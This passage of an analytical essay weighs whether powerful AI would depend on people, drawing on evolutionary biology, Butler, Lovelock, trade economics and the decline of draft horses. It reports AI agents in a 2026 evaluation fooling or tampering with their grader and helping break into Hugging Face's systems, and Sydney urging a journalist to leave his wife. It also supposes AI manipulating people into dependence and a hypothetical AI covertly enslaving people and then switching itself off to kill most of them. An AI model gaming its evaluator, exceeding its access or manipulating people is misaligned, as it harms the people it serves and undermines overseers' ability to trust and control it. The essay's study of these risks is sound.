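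*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which cooperation and complexity do not amount to a major transition unless the parts lose the capacity to reproduce independently. AI probably qualifies under the looser definition, but so does the steam engine, so we can infer very little from the label about whether people could give AI up.

The division of labour is easier to find. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), which argues for "conditional mutualism" between people and AI, suggests that people may rely on AI for memory, prediction, search and coordination, among other things. AI systems in turn rely on people for data and energy. This kind of arrangement has lasted for well over a billion years in the eukaryotic cell, but Agüera y Arcas expects the one between people and AI to change quickly. He thinks AI will become able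 to do any kind of information work and, once it has robot bodies, a great deal of physical work. He thinks the safest jobs are those in which customers care about having a person there, such as working as a barista. If he is right, people will depend on AI for more things as it becomes less dependent on them. That supports the first reading but undermines his claim that the dependence will be mutual.

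AI comes closest to a major transition in how it stores information. A language model holds patterns from an enormous body of human writing in a form that people can copy exactly, and developers keep and modify the models that perform well. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that AI may soon undergo Darwinian evolution, either with people choosing which systems reproduce, as breeders do with dogs, or with no one in control of the selection. Szathmáry's view is notable because he helped to invent the idea of major transitions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close the danger is. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) says that today's trends in AI resemble past transitions but are not yet evidence of a new one, because similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

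### What a merger with AI would involve

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) works out what would have to happen for people and AI to become a single individual in the biological sense. He starts from current AI, which people retrain and update but which has no offspring. Such systems could affect which people have the most children without merging with anyone. A merger might happen if AI lineages first reproduced and evolved on their own and then formed partnerships with people, or if children inherited AI from their parents.

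Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how inheritance could work. Society would give each child an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If one family's AI gave unusually good medical advice, more of that family's children would survive and pass on the AI along with their genes, and the combination would spread over many generations. Natural selection would then act on the person and the AI together. It could even favour people who were helpless without their AI, as long as the pair did well.

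Companies might also begin to reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, training and decisions in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site, hire new people and run the site much like the original. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep the employees who comply with the AI's routines.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. These possibilities also make a merger seem less friendly. According to the institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that year that people might one day provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. People's role would then be somewhat like that of mitochondria.

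According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024), the ancestor of mitochondria probably had thousands of genes, over 99 per cent of which have disappeared or moved to the nucleus. This is partly because a cell usually has only one nucleus but many copies of the mitochondrial genome, so it saves energy by keeping a gene in the nucleus. Human skills could disappear or move to AI for a similar reason, since every person has to learn a skill from scratch while a single model can hold it for everybody. The loss need not be total, though. No oxygen-using eukaryote has lost all its mitochondrial genes, and most lineages have changed little in this respect over the last billion years.

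Hochberg does not regard a loss of autonomy as "necessarily threatening", because past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable whole can still leave its parts badly off, and people, unlike mitochondria, would mind living badly. Rainey is more wary. He writes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in command, and that people could find themselves in "an essential but subordinate role".

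A partnership also might not stay good for both sides. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled AI lineages that can either help people or put all their resources into copying themselves. When one lineage helps people to prosper, its rivals share the benefit without using their own resources to help, so the helpful lineage falls behind. Helping is an advantage only if people reward it selectively. In the model, they do this by restoring helpful systems first after a breakdown that hits many copies at once. Bean plants similarly give less to nodules that supply little nitrogen. The reward works only if people can tell which systems were helpful, and only while AI still needs people for repairs. Real AI populations may behave differently, but any theory of human–AI mutualism needs to address the problem of free riders.

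### Whether earlier forms persist

Bratton asked whether people would give way to what comes next, and Agüera y Arcas said they would not, because "everything persists". Bacteria survived the appearance of eukaryotic cells and gained new places to live, including the guts of animals. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (2016) supports the general point, describing transitions as changes after which simpler and more complex forms coexist.

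Bacteria are a poor guide to human prospects, though, because they are a vast group of perhaps millions of species that could lose nearly all of them and still persist. Humans are one species, and more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived have died out. Several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive within the last 100,000 years, and all are now extinct. Neanderthal DNA still makes up roughly 2 per cent of the genome of most people outside Africa, but few people would want humans to persist only in that way.

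Even the list of major transitions offers less support than Agüera y Arcas suggests. He notes that the first three of the eight are speculative, while the forms from before and after each of the other five still exist. The earlier forms in those first three cases have no known free-living survivors. For example, many biologists think that life used RNA before it had DNA and proteins, but nobody has found an organism that still lives that way.

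Agüera y Arcas grants that the history of life includes die-offs, collapses and aggressive symbioses, but he still sees an overall pattern of things becoming more composite and complex. That pattern may well continue, with or without any particular species.

### How people become unable to go back

The first reading does not require a biological merger. People can also come to depend on something by adopting it willingly and then growing until they can no longer manage without it. Farming is the best example.

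In *Against the Grain* (2017), Scott asks whether people domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated people. Early farmers favoured plants whose ripe grains stayed on the stalk, which made harvesting easier but left wheat unable to spread its own seed well. Farmers cleared fields for it, weeded and watered it, and it spread from a corner of the Middle East across much of the world. But they worked hard, ate a narrower diet and caught more infectious diseases than the foragers before them, and in many places their skeletons were shorter. Grain also ripens above ground at a predictable time, so tax collectors could easily find it, and Scott thinks this helped the first states control their subjects.

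Agüera y Arcas asks how much choice farmers had once agriculture took hold, even though wheat had no plan. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people by foraging and 1,000 by farming. Once 1,000 people live there, giving up farming would leave 900 of them without food. The valley came to depend on wheat as each family planted a little more, without anyone deciding that it should.

He tells the history of coal and electricity in much the same way. Both helped the population grow far beyond what the old methods could support. The Romantics and the hippie communes of the 1960s wanted to escape this dependence, and a few people could, but not whole countries.

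AI could have a similar effect. A hospital that uses it to read scans might take on more patients than its radiologists could handle alone, and would then have to turn people away if it switched the system off. Competition can also force businesses to use AI. Agüera y Arcas retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford in which aliens arrive who want only to be useful and will work for nothing. Any business that refuses to use them fails. Most people lose their jobs, spending collapses, and soon the whole economy does too. No business can give up the aliens on its own, even though nearly everyone would gain if every business did.

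Agüera y Arcas uses the electromagnetic pulse to show where such dependence leads. He expects it to cause mass death in the United States, though it would not affect the Pirahã at all. His prediction is at the pessimistic end of expert opinion. An American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 put out some streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,300 kilometres away, but left most of the power on. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded that one such explosion could black out a region but was unlikely to bring down the national grid. Still, even a regional blackout would do far more harm now than in 1924, so he is right that greater dependence has made people more vulnerable.

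AI adds the risk that many systems will fail together. Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and often the same data centres, so a single fault can affect all of them. Similarly, many of Ireland's rural poor in the 1840s lived on one variety of potato, and about a million people died after blight destroyed it. People can limit this risk by using several suppliers or keeping an older method as a backup, without giving up what they depend on.

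### Masters who need their servants

Philosophers argued that power can hide dependence long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel imagines two people who each want the other to recognise them as free. They fight, one gives in out of fear of death, and the winner makes the loser a servant. But the master does not respect the servant's opinion, so the servant's recognition is worth little. The master also consumes things without working on them, while the servant learns through work to shape the world and comes to see his own mind in what he has made.

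If people are the master and AI is the servant, Hegel's story implies that people will lose abilities as AI takes over the work, which researchers call deskilling. However, half of Hegel's argument is about recognition and self-awareness. Wheat has neither, and philosophers disagree about whether AI could. The practical half still applies, because people who never do a job may be unable to do it when they have to. But masters don't necessarily lose their power. Slaveholders in ancient Rome and the American South depended on the people they enslaved, yet kept control of them for generations.

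In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood explained why the powerful often fail to notice such dependence. She described "backgrounding", in which a dominant group relies on the work of others but treats it as background to its own achievements. Men have done this with women's housework, colonisers with the labour of the people they colonised, and humans with nature. People who don't regard something as a contribution are unlikely to keep track of it. For example, nobody had counted India's vultures district by district before their numbers collapsed.

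Plumwood's argument explains how people can overlook a dependence, but it does not show that the dependence exists. A person who denies needing something may be right. People also do not overlook AI at present, when companies advertise it widely. Backgrounding is more likely later, if AI becomes as ordinary as electricity and people notice it only when it fails.

### A supplier that understands people

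Agüera y Arcas accepts that AI differs from wheat in an important way. He thinks it is absurd to ask whether wheat, money or the cat will be our boss, but not necessarily absurd to ask this about AI, because AI can model every aspect of human behaviour, including jealousy and the wish to control others. In 2023 Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Agüera y Arcas does not want AI to act that way, but he thinks the ability to model such behaviour is useful because AI has to understand people to deal with them.

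He also thinks AI agents have no reason to compete with people as rival apes would. But they can work against people without any interest in status. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. About 700 of these agents also helped break into the live computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

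This matters for the first reading because that reading compares AI to suppliers that cannot scheme. Farmers choose which wheat to sow, and wheat can influence them only by growing well. An AI system could flatter or mislead the people who decide whether to keep it, and so make them more dependent than they would choose to be. Agüera y Arcas already finds chatbots too obsequious. AI systems that people could not do without might also be able to use the power that this dependence gave them, which bees cannot do with fruit growers.

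## The view that powerful AI would need people

The second reading is that AI would be dominant but would still need people, and so would keep them alive. Its defenders disagree about what people would supply. Samuel Butler thought machines would need people to build and tend them. The scientist James Lovelock thought machines would need a cool planet, which living things maintain. More recent writers think AI would want human labour and find it cheaper to pay for that labour than to do without it.

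### Butler's dependent machines

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In his letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, he asked what sort of creature would rule the Earth after people, and answered that people were building their own successors. He described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. People keep the useful designs and drop the rest, which shapes machines much as natural selection shapes animals.

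Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be better off for it. He argued that people mostly treat their animals kindly, and that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. Machines would need people to fuel and repair them, help them reproduce, and turn their remains into new machines. Butler wrote that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died and no more could be brought in, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off if people died out.

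Butler made almost all of the second reading's argument some ninety years before the first AI programs. He argues that machines would depend on people, so they would have an interest in keeping people alive and would therefore treat them kindly. The last step relies on too favorable a view of how farm animals live. He even claims that people eating meat has made animals happier on the whole, which is hard to believe given the conditions on battery farms.

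Butler himself puts a time limit on the dependence. He says the birth of new machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says they depend entirely on people only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He thinks people may end the dependence themselves, because they want machines to reproduce. Nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines", and in 1863 they were already using machines to help make machines.

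Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if people find they cannot manage without machines, this only proves that their servitude has begun. The letter is satire, so readers need not take the war as a serious proposal, but Butler clearly did not suggest that people could rely on the machines' kindness.

Butler made this plainer when he reused the passage. He recalled in a later preface that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. It then became part of *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. The treatise includes the hope of kind treatment in nearly the same words, but as the opinion of other people, whom its writer considers dangerously complacent. In the letter it was "reasonable to suppose" that machines would be kind,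 but in the novel there is only "reason to hope" so, and the machines will rule with "a rod of iron".

The treatise also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because they need people's help. It points out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The comparison is a good one, but it should not comfort anyone who hopes AI will depend on people as clover depends on bees, since bees cannot bargain over pollination.

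*We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, updates Butler's argument. Stock imagines a moderately clever AI that decides to make people its servants without telling them. It would get them to build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths (work too messy for robots) and put monitoring devices everywhere. Stock observes that people are already doing all this and are cheap, and he asks why a superintelligence would want to be rid of them.

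Stock then describes how AI could get rid of people if it did want to. It would wait a hundred years while people trained robots to do every human job and forgot how to live without technology. Then it would switch itself off. With no power, water or transport, 95 per cent of people would die within months, and the AI could later restart with its machines intact. Stock does not expect this to happen, and the 95 per cent is a guess. But in his story, AI stops needing people during the time they serve it. The shutdown works only because by then people depend on AI, as the first reading predicts, and AI no longer depends on them.

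### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he applied the idea to AI. He predicted that AI systems would begin to design and build themselves, and he called these systems cyborgs even though they would have no biological parts. He argued that they would not go to war with people, because both would need the living world to keep the planet cool.

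In a passage in the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*, Lovelock writes that the sun's output has risen by 20 per cent over the last 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the Earth's surface to about 50°C. Living things helped prevent that by removing carbon dioxide, which traps heat, from the air. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock gives the example of coccolithophores, tiny marine algae that build shells of calcium carbonate. When they die, their shells pile up on the seabed, and the carbon stays locked in chalk and limestone.

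In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson made a computer model called Daisyworld to show that living things could regulate a climate without foresight. In the model, a slowly brightening sun warms a planet where only daisies grow. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do best while the planet is cold, and they warm it as they spread. As the sun grows stronger, white daisies do better because they reflect heat, and their spread cools the planet. These changes keep the temperature fairly steady.

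Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould were among the critics of Gaia, which many scientists thought attributed a purpose to the planet. Watson later distanced himself from Lovelock's view that any planet with life will regulate its own climate. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that living things have a large effect on the Earth's temperature, which scientists now widely accept.

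This view also depends on AI being vulnerable to heat. Lovelock put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet, including electronic life, at an average temperature of 47°C. Ordinary computer chips run much hotter than that, but his limit was based on what would happen to the planet next. Warm oceans put more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps more heat, and eventually the Earth becomes like Venus. He thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would come near 47°C in the imaginable future, but he feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the living things that keep the planet cool.

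A cautious AI on Earth would therefore have a good reason not to wreck the biosphere. It might also expect surprises if it tried to replace it. The designers of Biosphere 2, which was far simpler than a planet, did not foresee that its bare concrete would disrupt the air supply.

But this is a reason to keep algae and forests. Living things affected the climate for billions of years before people existed. People are now heating the planet by burning fossil fuels, so an AI that cared only about temperature might prefer fewer of them. The London Review of Books makes the same objection, that humans may not be necessary for controlling the climate, and raises the possibility that the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

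In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interviewer put the question to Lovelock. He replied that nobody could remove the plants, because something has to turn sunlight into energy and food. The function of people, he said, was "more on the intelligence level". Intelligence is an odd thing for AI to need from people, since in the same interview he expected the cyborgs to think roughly 10,000 times faster than people do.

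The cyborgs might be able to replace even the plants. Lovelock told the interviewer that they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), another extract from the book, published in Nautilus, he says that they will need people and the organic world "initially at least". Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019) reports that Lovelock thought they might later replace carbon-based life with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. With few green plants left, oxygen levels would plummet. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he imagined that the cyborgs would grieve for people no more than people mourn their own ancestor species.

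Lovelock predicted a peaceful handover to AI and did not claim that it would always need people. He was cheerful about this because he cared most that understanding survive in the universe, in whatever form. Readers who care about the survival of people will find *Novacene* much less comforting than he did.

### What ants could sell

Lovelock's cyborgs don't trade with people. Other writers expect people to survive by trading with AI, and the usual objection is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that those who make this objection are wrong about why people don't trade with ants.

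Grace thinks ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carrying glue into cracks, digging tunnels for cables, checking walls for smoke or leaks, and keeping other insects off crops. They could also agree to leave people's kitchens. People couldn't get most of this by force, because attacking an ant colony yields only dead ants and a little dirt.

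The ants' wages would be low. If an ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace allows $5 to make the offer attractive. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that. The ants could therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in America costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the ants would be cheaper even if the guesses were well off.

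According to Grace, the deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants, and they could not remember or keep a promise if someone did. AI and people would not have this problem. An AI would not need to share its most advanced ideas with people to hire them, just as a householder would not need to teach ants philosophy before asking them to leave. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people can eventually, but argues that this may come well after it becomes very powerful.

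Critics answered that dogs have gained little from being able to communicate with people. People and dogs understand each other fairly well, and a dog will work for a biscuit, but its owner decides what the work is and what the dog gets for it. When people wanted more obedient dogs, they bred them. Dogs can't negotiate a contract, so a defender of Grace could say that communication is still part of the barrier. Slavery is a harder case for her, because slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and could have hired them, but took their labour by force.

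Her own example of pest control also shows how people can use ants without bargaining with them. Chinese citrus growers have protected their trees with ants for well over 1,500 years by moving nests into the orchards. An AI that understood human behaviour well might likewise get what it wanted by arranging people's surroundings or persuading them that the work was their own idea.

Another reply is that even if people could talk to ants and the ants kept their promises, trade would make sense only if nobody could build something that did the job for less. For example, a fit person on an exercise bike can generate about 100 watts. Eight hours of pedalling would produce 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth 12 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is far less than the cost of the food the person would need. An AI that wanted electricity would build a solar panel rather than hire cyclists, however well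 they followed instructions.

Human workers might also be risky to employ. If one in a hundred tried to sabotage the machines, an AI would have to guard against all of them, and the guards could cost more than the work is worth. But people could also ask to be paid for keeping the peace. If poisoning an ant nest costs $20 and the ants would move out for $1, paying them is cheaper. A stronger party can also threaten the weaker one, though, and if the threat is believed, it doesn't have to pay. People would do better in such a bargain if they could do a lot of damage in a fight, whether or not AI needed them.

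### Peace between unequal species

A broader argument, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that species with different goals rarely set out to destroy each other, even when one is much stronger. Ethiopian wolves could eat young gelada monkeys, but they mostly leave them alone and hunt rodents among the herd, where they catch more. The wolves may also give the monkeys some protection from other predators. People could probably kill off honeybees, but they have good reason to look after them.

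Powerful AI might find people worth keeping for their senses and their skill with their hands. If it wanted a rare orchid, for example, it could build robots to search the forests, or it could hire people, who can already walk through them. It might also keep people in case they proved useful later. Similarly, suppose bees had worried about the rise of humans 12,000 years ago. They would have been right that humans were becoming dangerous, but if they had understood pollination, they might also have predicted that humans would want to keep them.

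When neither side has anything the other wants, the stronger often avoids or ignores the weaker. Swimmers avoid jellyfish but nobody tries to exterminate them, and most people never think about plankton. According to this argument, greater power would not necessarily change that behavior, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier, not only killing. A diver who could kill every jellyfish in the sea with one device might well just drive off the nearest one.

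The argument does show that a powerful AI would not have to be hostile. But it is seriously flawed as a way to estimate the danger, because it is based on pairs of species that live side by side, and most of these need different things or hardly ever meet. The cases that matter for people are those in which the stronger party wants the place where the weaker one lives. Farmers who clear a rainforest have nothing against the frogs in it, and may never notice them, but the frogs still die. People and AI would share the Earth's land and energy, so peaceful relations with plankton are weak evidence that they would get along. Greater power would make it easier for an AI to replace people as well as to cooperate with them.

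### Gains from trade

Economists have a stronger argument for trade between unequal parties. In 1817, the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Portugal could produce a unit of wine and a unit of cloth with 170 hours of work, while England needed 220. If Portugal made both units of wine and England made both units of cloth, Portugal would need only 160 hours and England 200.

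The same arithmetic applies to an AI system and a human technician. Suppose that in an hour the AI can write 20 programs or do 5 repairs, and the technician can write 1 program or do 1 repair. The AI is better at both jobs. But in the time the AI takes to do a repair, it could have written 4 programs, while the technician could have written only 1 in the time he or she takes. The technician therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, which means giving up less other work to do each one.

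On its own, the AI might spend two hours on repairs and eight on programs, and the technician might divide the day equally. Now let the technician do nothing but repairs, keep five of them and sell the other five to the AI for 2 programs each:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 160 programs, 10 repairs | 170 programs, 10 repairs |
| Technician | 5 programs, 5 repairs | 10 programs, 5 repairs |

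Both end the day with more, and any price between 1 and 4 programs per repair would have this effect.

The technician can even gain when the AI improves. If the AI learned to write 200 programs an hour but could still do only 5 repairs an hour, it could write 40 programs in the time one repair takes, so it could afford to pay the technician far more than before. The economist Noah Smith uses this reasoning to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. In his view, something, perhaps the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AI systems, and people will do the jobs those systems are too busy to do.

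### When the weaker side loses

Ricardo's result shows that the weaker party gains from trade, but not that it gains enough to live on. With the original figures, the AI would never pay more than 4 programs for a repair, so the technician's ten hours of work are worth at most 40 programs. If a day's food and shelter cost 50 programs, the technician can't earn enough to survive, even by specializing in the right job. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that the principle shows who should do which task to maximize output, but not what anyone gets paid. The price of human labour could fall to nearly zero without contradicting the principle.

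*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises two objections to Smith. The first is that the technician's food takes land and energy that might benefit the AI more if it used them itself. The second is that people who could have an AI surgeon would not want a worse human one just because the AI was busy.

The example also assumes that there is only one AI and that its day has ten hours. Workers and countries have such fixed limits, at least for a while, but *AI alignment through comparative advantage* observes that an AI is not a fixed-size entity. If building and running another machine that does 5 repairs an hour costs 3 programs an hour, each repair costs 0.6 programs. The technician could write a program in the time a repair takes and so would not sell a repair for less than 1 program. The AI would therefore stop buying repairs and build the machine. Smith is right that a shortage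 of chips could prevent this for a time, but AI systems would have a strong incentive to end the shortage.

The other gap in the argument is that the AI could take what people own instead of trading for it. Suppose the technician owns a field where solar panels could power machines that write 500 programs a day. Trading with the technician gained the AI only 10 extra programs a day, so it would do much better by taking the field, unless something stopped it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a historical parallel in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade.

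Yudkowsky argues that an AI would spare the Earth only if it cared about something there. He was answering people who think that AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. People could buy the sunlight only if they used it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light.

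*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces these failures to Ricardo's assumption that each party owns itself and can walk away. Portugal would refuse a trade that left it worse off than making its own wine and cloth. If the ruler of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted the Portuguese to make whatever they made most efficiently, but they could not have refused and would have had only what he chose to leave them. The second reading assumes that AI is dominant, which puts people in the position of the conquered Portuguese.

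*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human labour will stay valuable because people will own the AI systems and spend the profits on goods and services from other people. That may be a good reason to expect jobs while people are in charge, but it doesn't apply if AI systems control themselves and everything else.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people if they already have guarantees against seizure, but that it cannot provide those guarantees. People would therefore need secure rights before trade could protect them.

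In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Without such rights, they think, each side's best strategy is to disable or destroy the other. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If contracts let the two sides trade, and years of trade raise the value of peace to 6, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still do better to attack a partner that was about to attack, so each would also need some reason to trust the other.

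This is a better argument than Butler's because it gives both people and AI a reason to keep the peace, and it requires only that AI gain more from trading with people than from robbing them, even if it could survive without them. A sufficiently powerful AI might win a war with so few losses that attacking was worth 10 to it instead of 4, and trade worth 6 would then not deter it. Salib and Goldstein say their proposal is no panacea. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they accept that trade may eventually stop benefiting people, but they expect this to take substantially longer than most others assume, because very capable AI systems would have so many more valuable things to do with their time.

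## The view that dependence ends when a substitute appears

Butler expected machines to depend entirely on people until they could reproduce on their own, and Lovelock thought AI might eventually replace even the plants. Critics of the second reading think dependence often ends this way. Americans bred millions of horses while they needed them for ploughing and transport, and far fewer once they had engines. An AI able to take control from people could probably also find substitutes for them, so it would need them less just as it became dangerous.

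### The gorilla problem

Russell described the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally caused their own marginalisation by giving rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. AI developers would be doing something similar on purpose.

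Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the reasoning in three steps:

1. Human intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build machines with superhuman intelligence.
3. Therefore people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over machines far more powerful than themselves.

This conclusion is a warning, and Russell thinks people could respond by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. The second species argument, in the version that AI Impacts sets out, goes further:

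1. Humans get their way over other animals, for example when both want the same land, mainly because humans have better cognitive abilities.
2. If something with better cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will have better cognitive abilities than humans.
4. Therefore humans will lose control of the future, and it will lose most of its value.

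The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses a two-line version of this argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He points out that if AI is like an alien species, people get to build it, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. The second premise is also doubtful, because people could lose control to an AI that looked after them well.

Neither argument mentions dependence, so anyone who expects AI to get rid of people must also show that it could manage without them.

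### Whether a superintelligence would need people

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people would be almost useless to a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The book's online supplement gives chess as an example in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* A person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis also often do worse than the AI alone. A superintelligence that wanted different points of view could get more variety by designing many kinds of AI than by consulting people.

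Others hope that AI would keep people around because it valued something they provide. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love people because they are good at simplifying things. Another page of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, responds with the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, and people make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if its idea of symmetry favoured people, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies with few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for an AI to keep people alive and well, "it has to care about us at least a little".

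This reasoning is about what an AI would make if it could make anything. It applies less to an AI in a world that already has eight billion people, many of them doing useful work. Replacing something that works takes time and money, so people might be worth employing for years even if they were far from the best possible workers. American farmers were in much the same position with their horses when tractors arrived.

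### The American working horse

People worked horses for some four thousand years before engines replaced them, and for most of that time new technology made horses more useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of English canals, where a horse could pull about 50 times as much as on land. Cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, so canals did not put horses out of work as some observers had expected.

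The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, even though railways had seemed a greater threat to them. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches a day fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833, but passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

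Horses alone reached 21.4 million on American farms at the start of 1915, according to *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, and then declined every year. Mules kept increasing until 1925. Figures for both together appear in a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*:

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Change since the previous row |
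|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −44% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | −46% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | −57% |

By 1960 only about three million were left.

Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules because the early ones were poor substitutes. A sales booklet from 1915 said that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940, more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no draft animals. But tractors kept improving, and a 1943 study in the South found that they cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their draft animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

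Horses also became cheaper to feed. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But a horse still needed shelter and daily care even when it had no work, while an idle tractor cost very little to keep.

Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them. Csorba reports that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of that number for animal food. The share had risen to 49 per cent by 1956, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Much of the decline in horse numbers probably came from farmers not breeding replacements for horses that died.

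Horses survived the loss of nearly all their work, but in much smaller numbers and mainly because people like them. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the horse population reached a low in the 1970s and has slowly recovered. Many of the jobs horses still do, such as racing and giving pony rides, are ones that only a horse can do.

This history is strong evidence against the idea that a species is safe because it has been needed for thousands of years, but weaker evidence about what would happen to people. There were 26 million horses and mules because people bred them for work, and the number fell when people stopped. People have children whether or not anyone has a job for them, so losing their usefulness would not by itself reduce their numbers. They would be in danger if they could no longer get food, or if something else took their land.

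### Why people may not go the way of horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, often compared workers to horses. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a 1982 article in which he argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced human muscle but computers were taking over the work of the human nervous system. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of people in production would shrink the way the role of horses had shrunk until tractors replaced them all.

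Leontief seemed to be right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent, but unemployment has generally been far lower since. Many economists therefore treat his comparison of workers to horses as a failed prediction. That judgment may be premature, because anyone who predicted the decline of horses before 1900 would also have been wrong for a long time.

The economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, argue that people can avoid the horses' fate. They think human labour may well lose its importance eventually, but people have other advantages:

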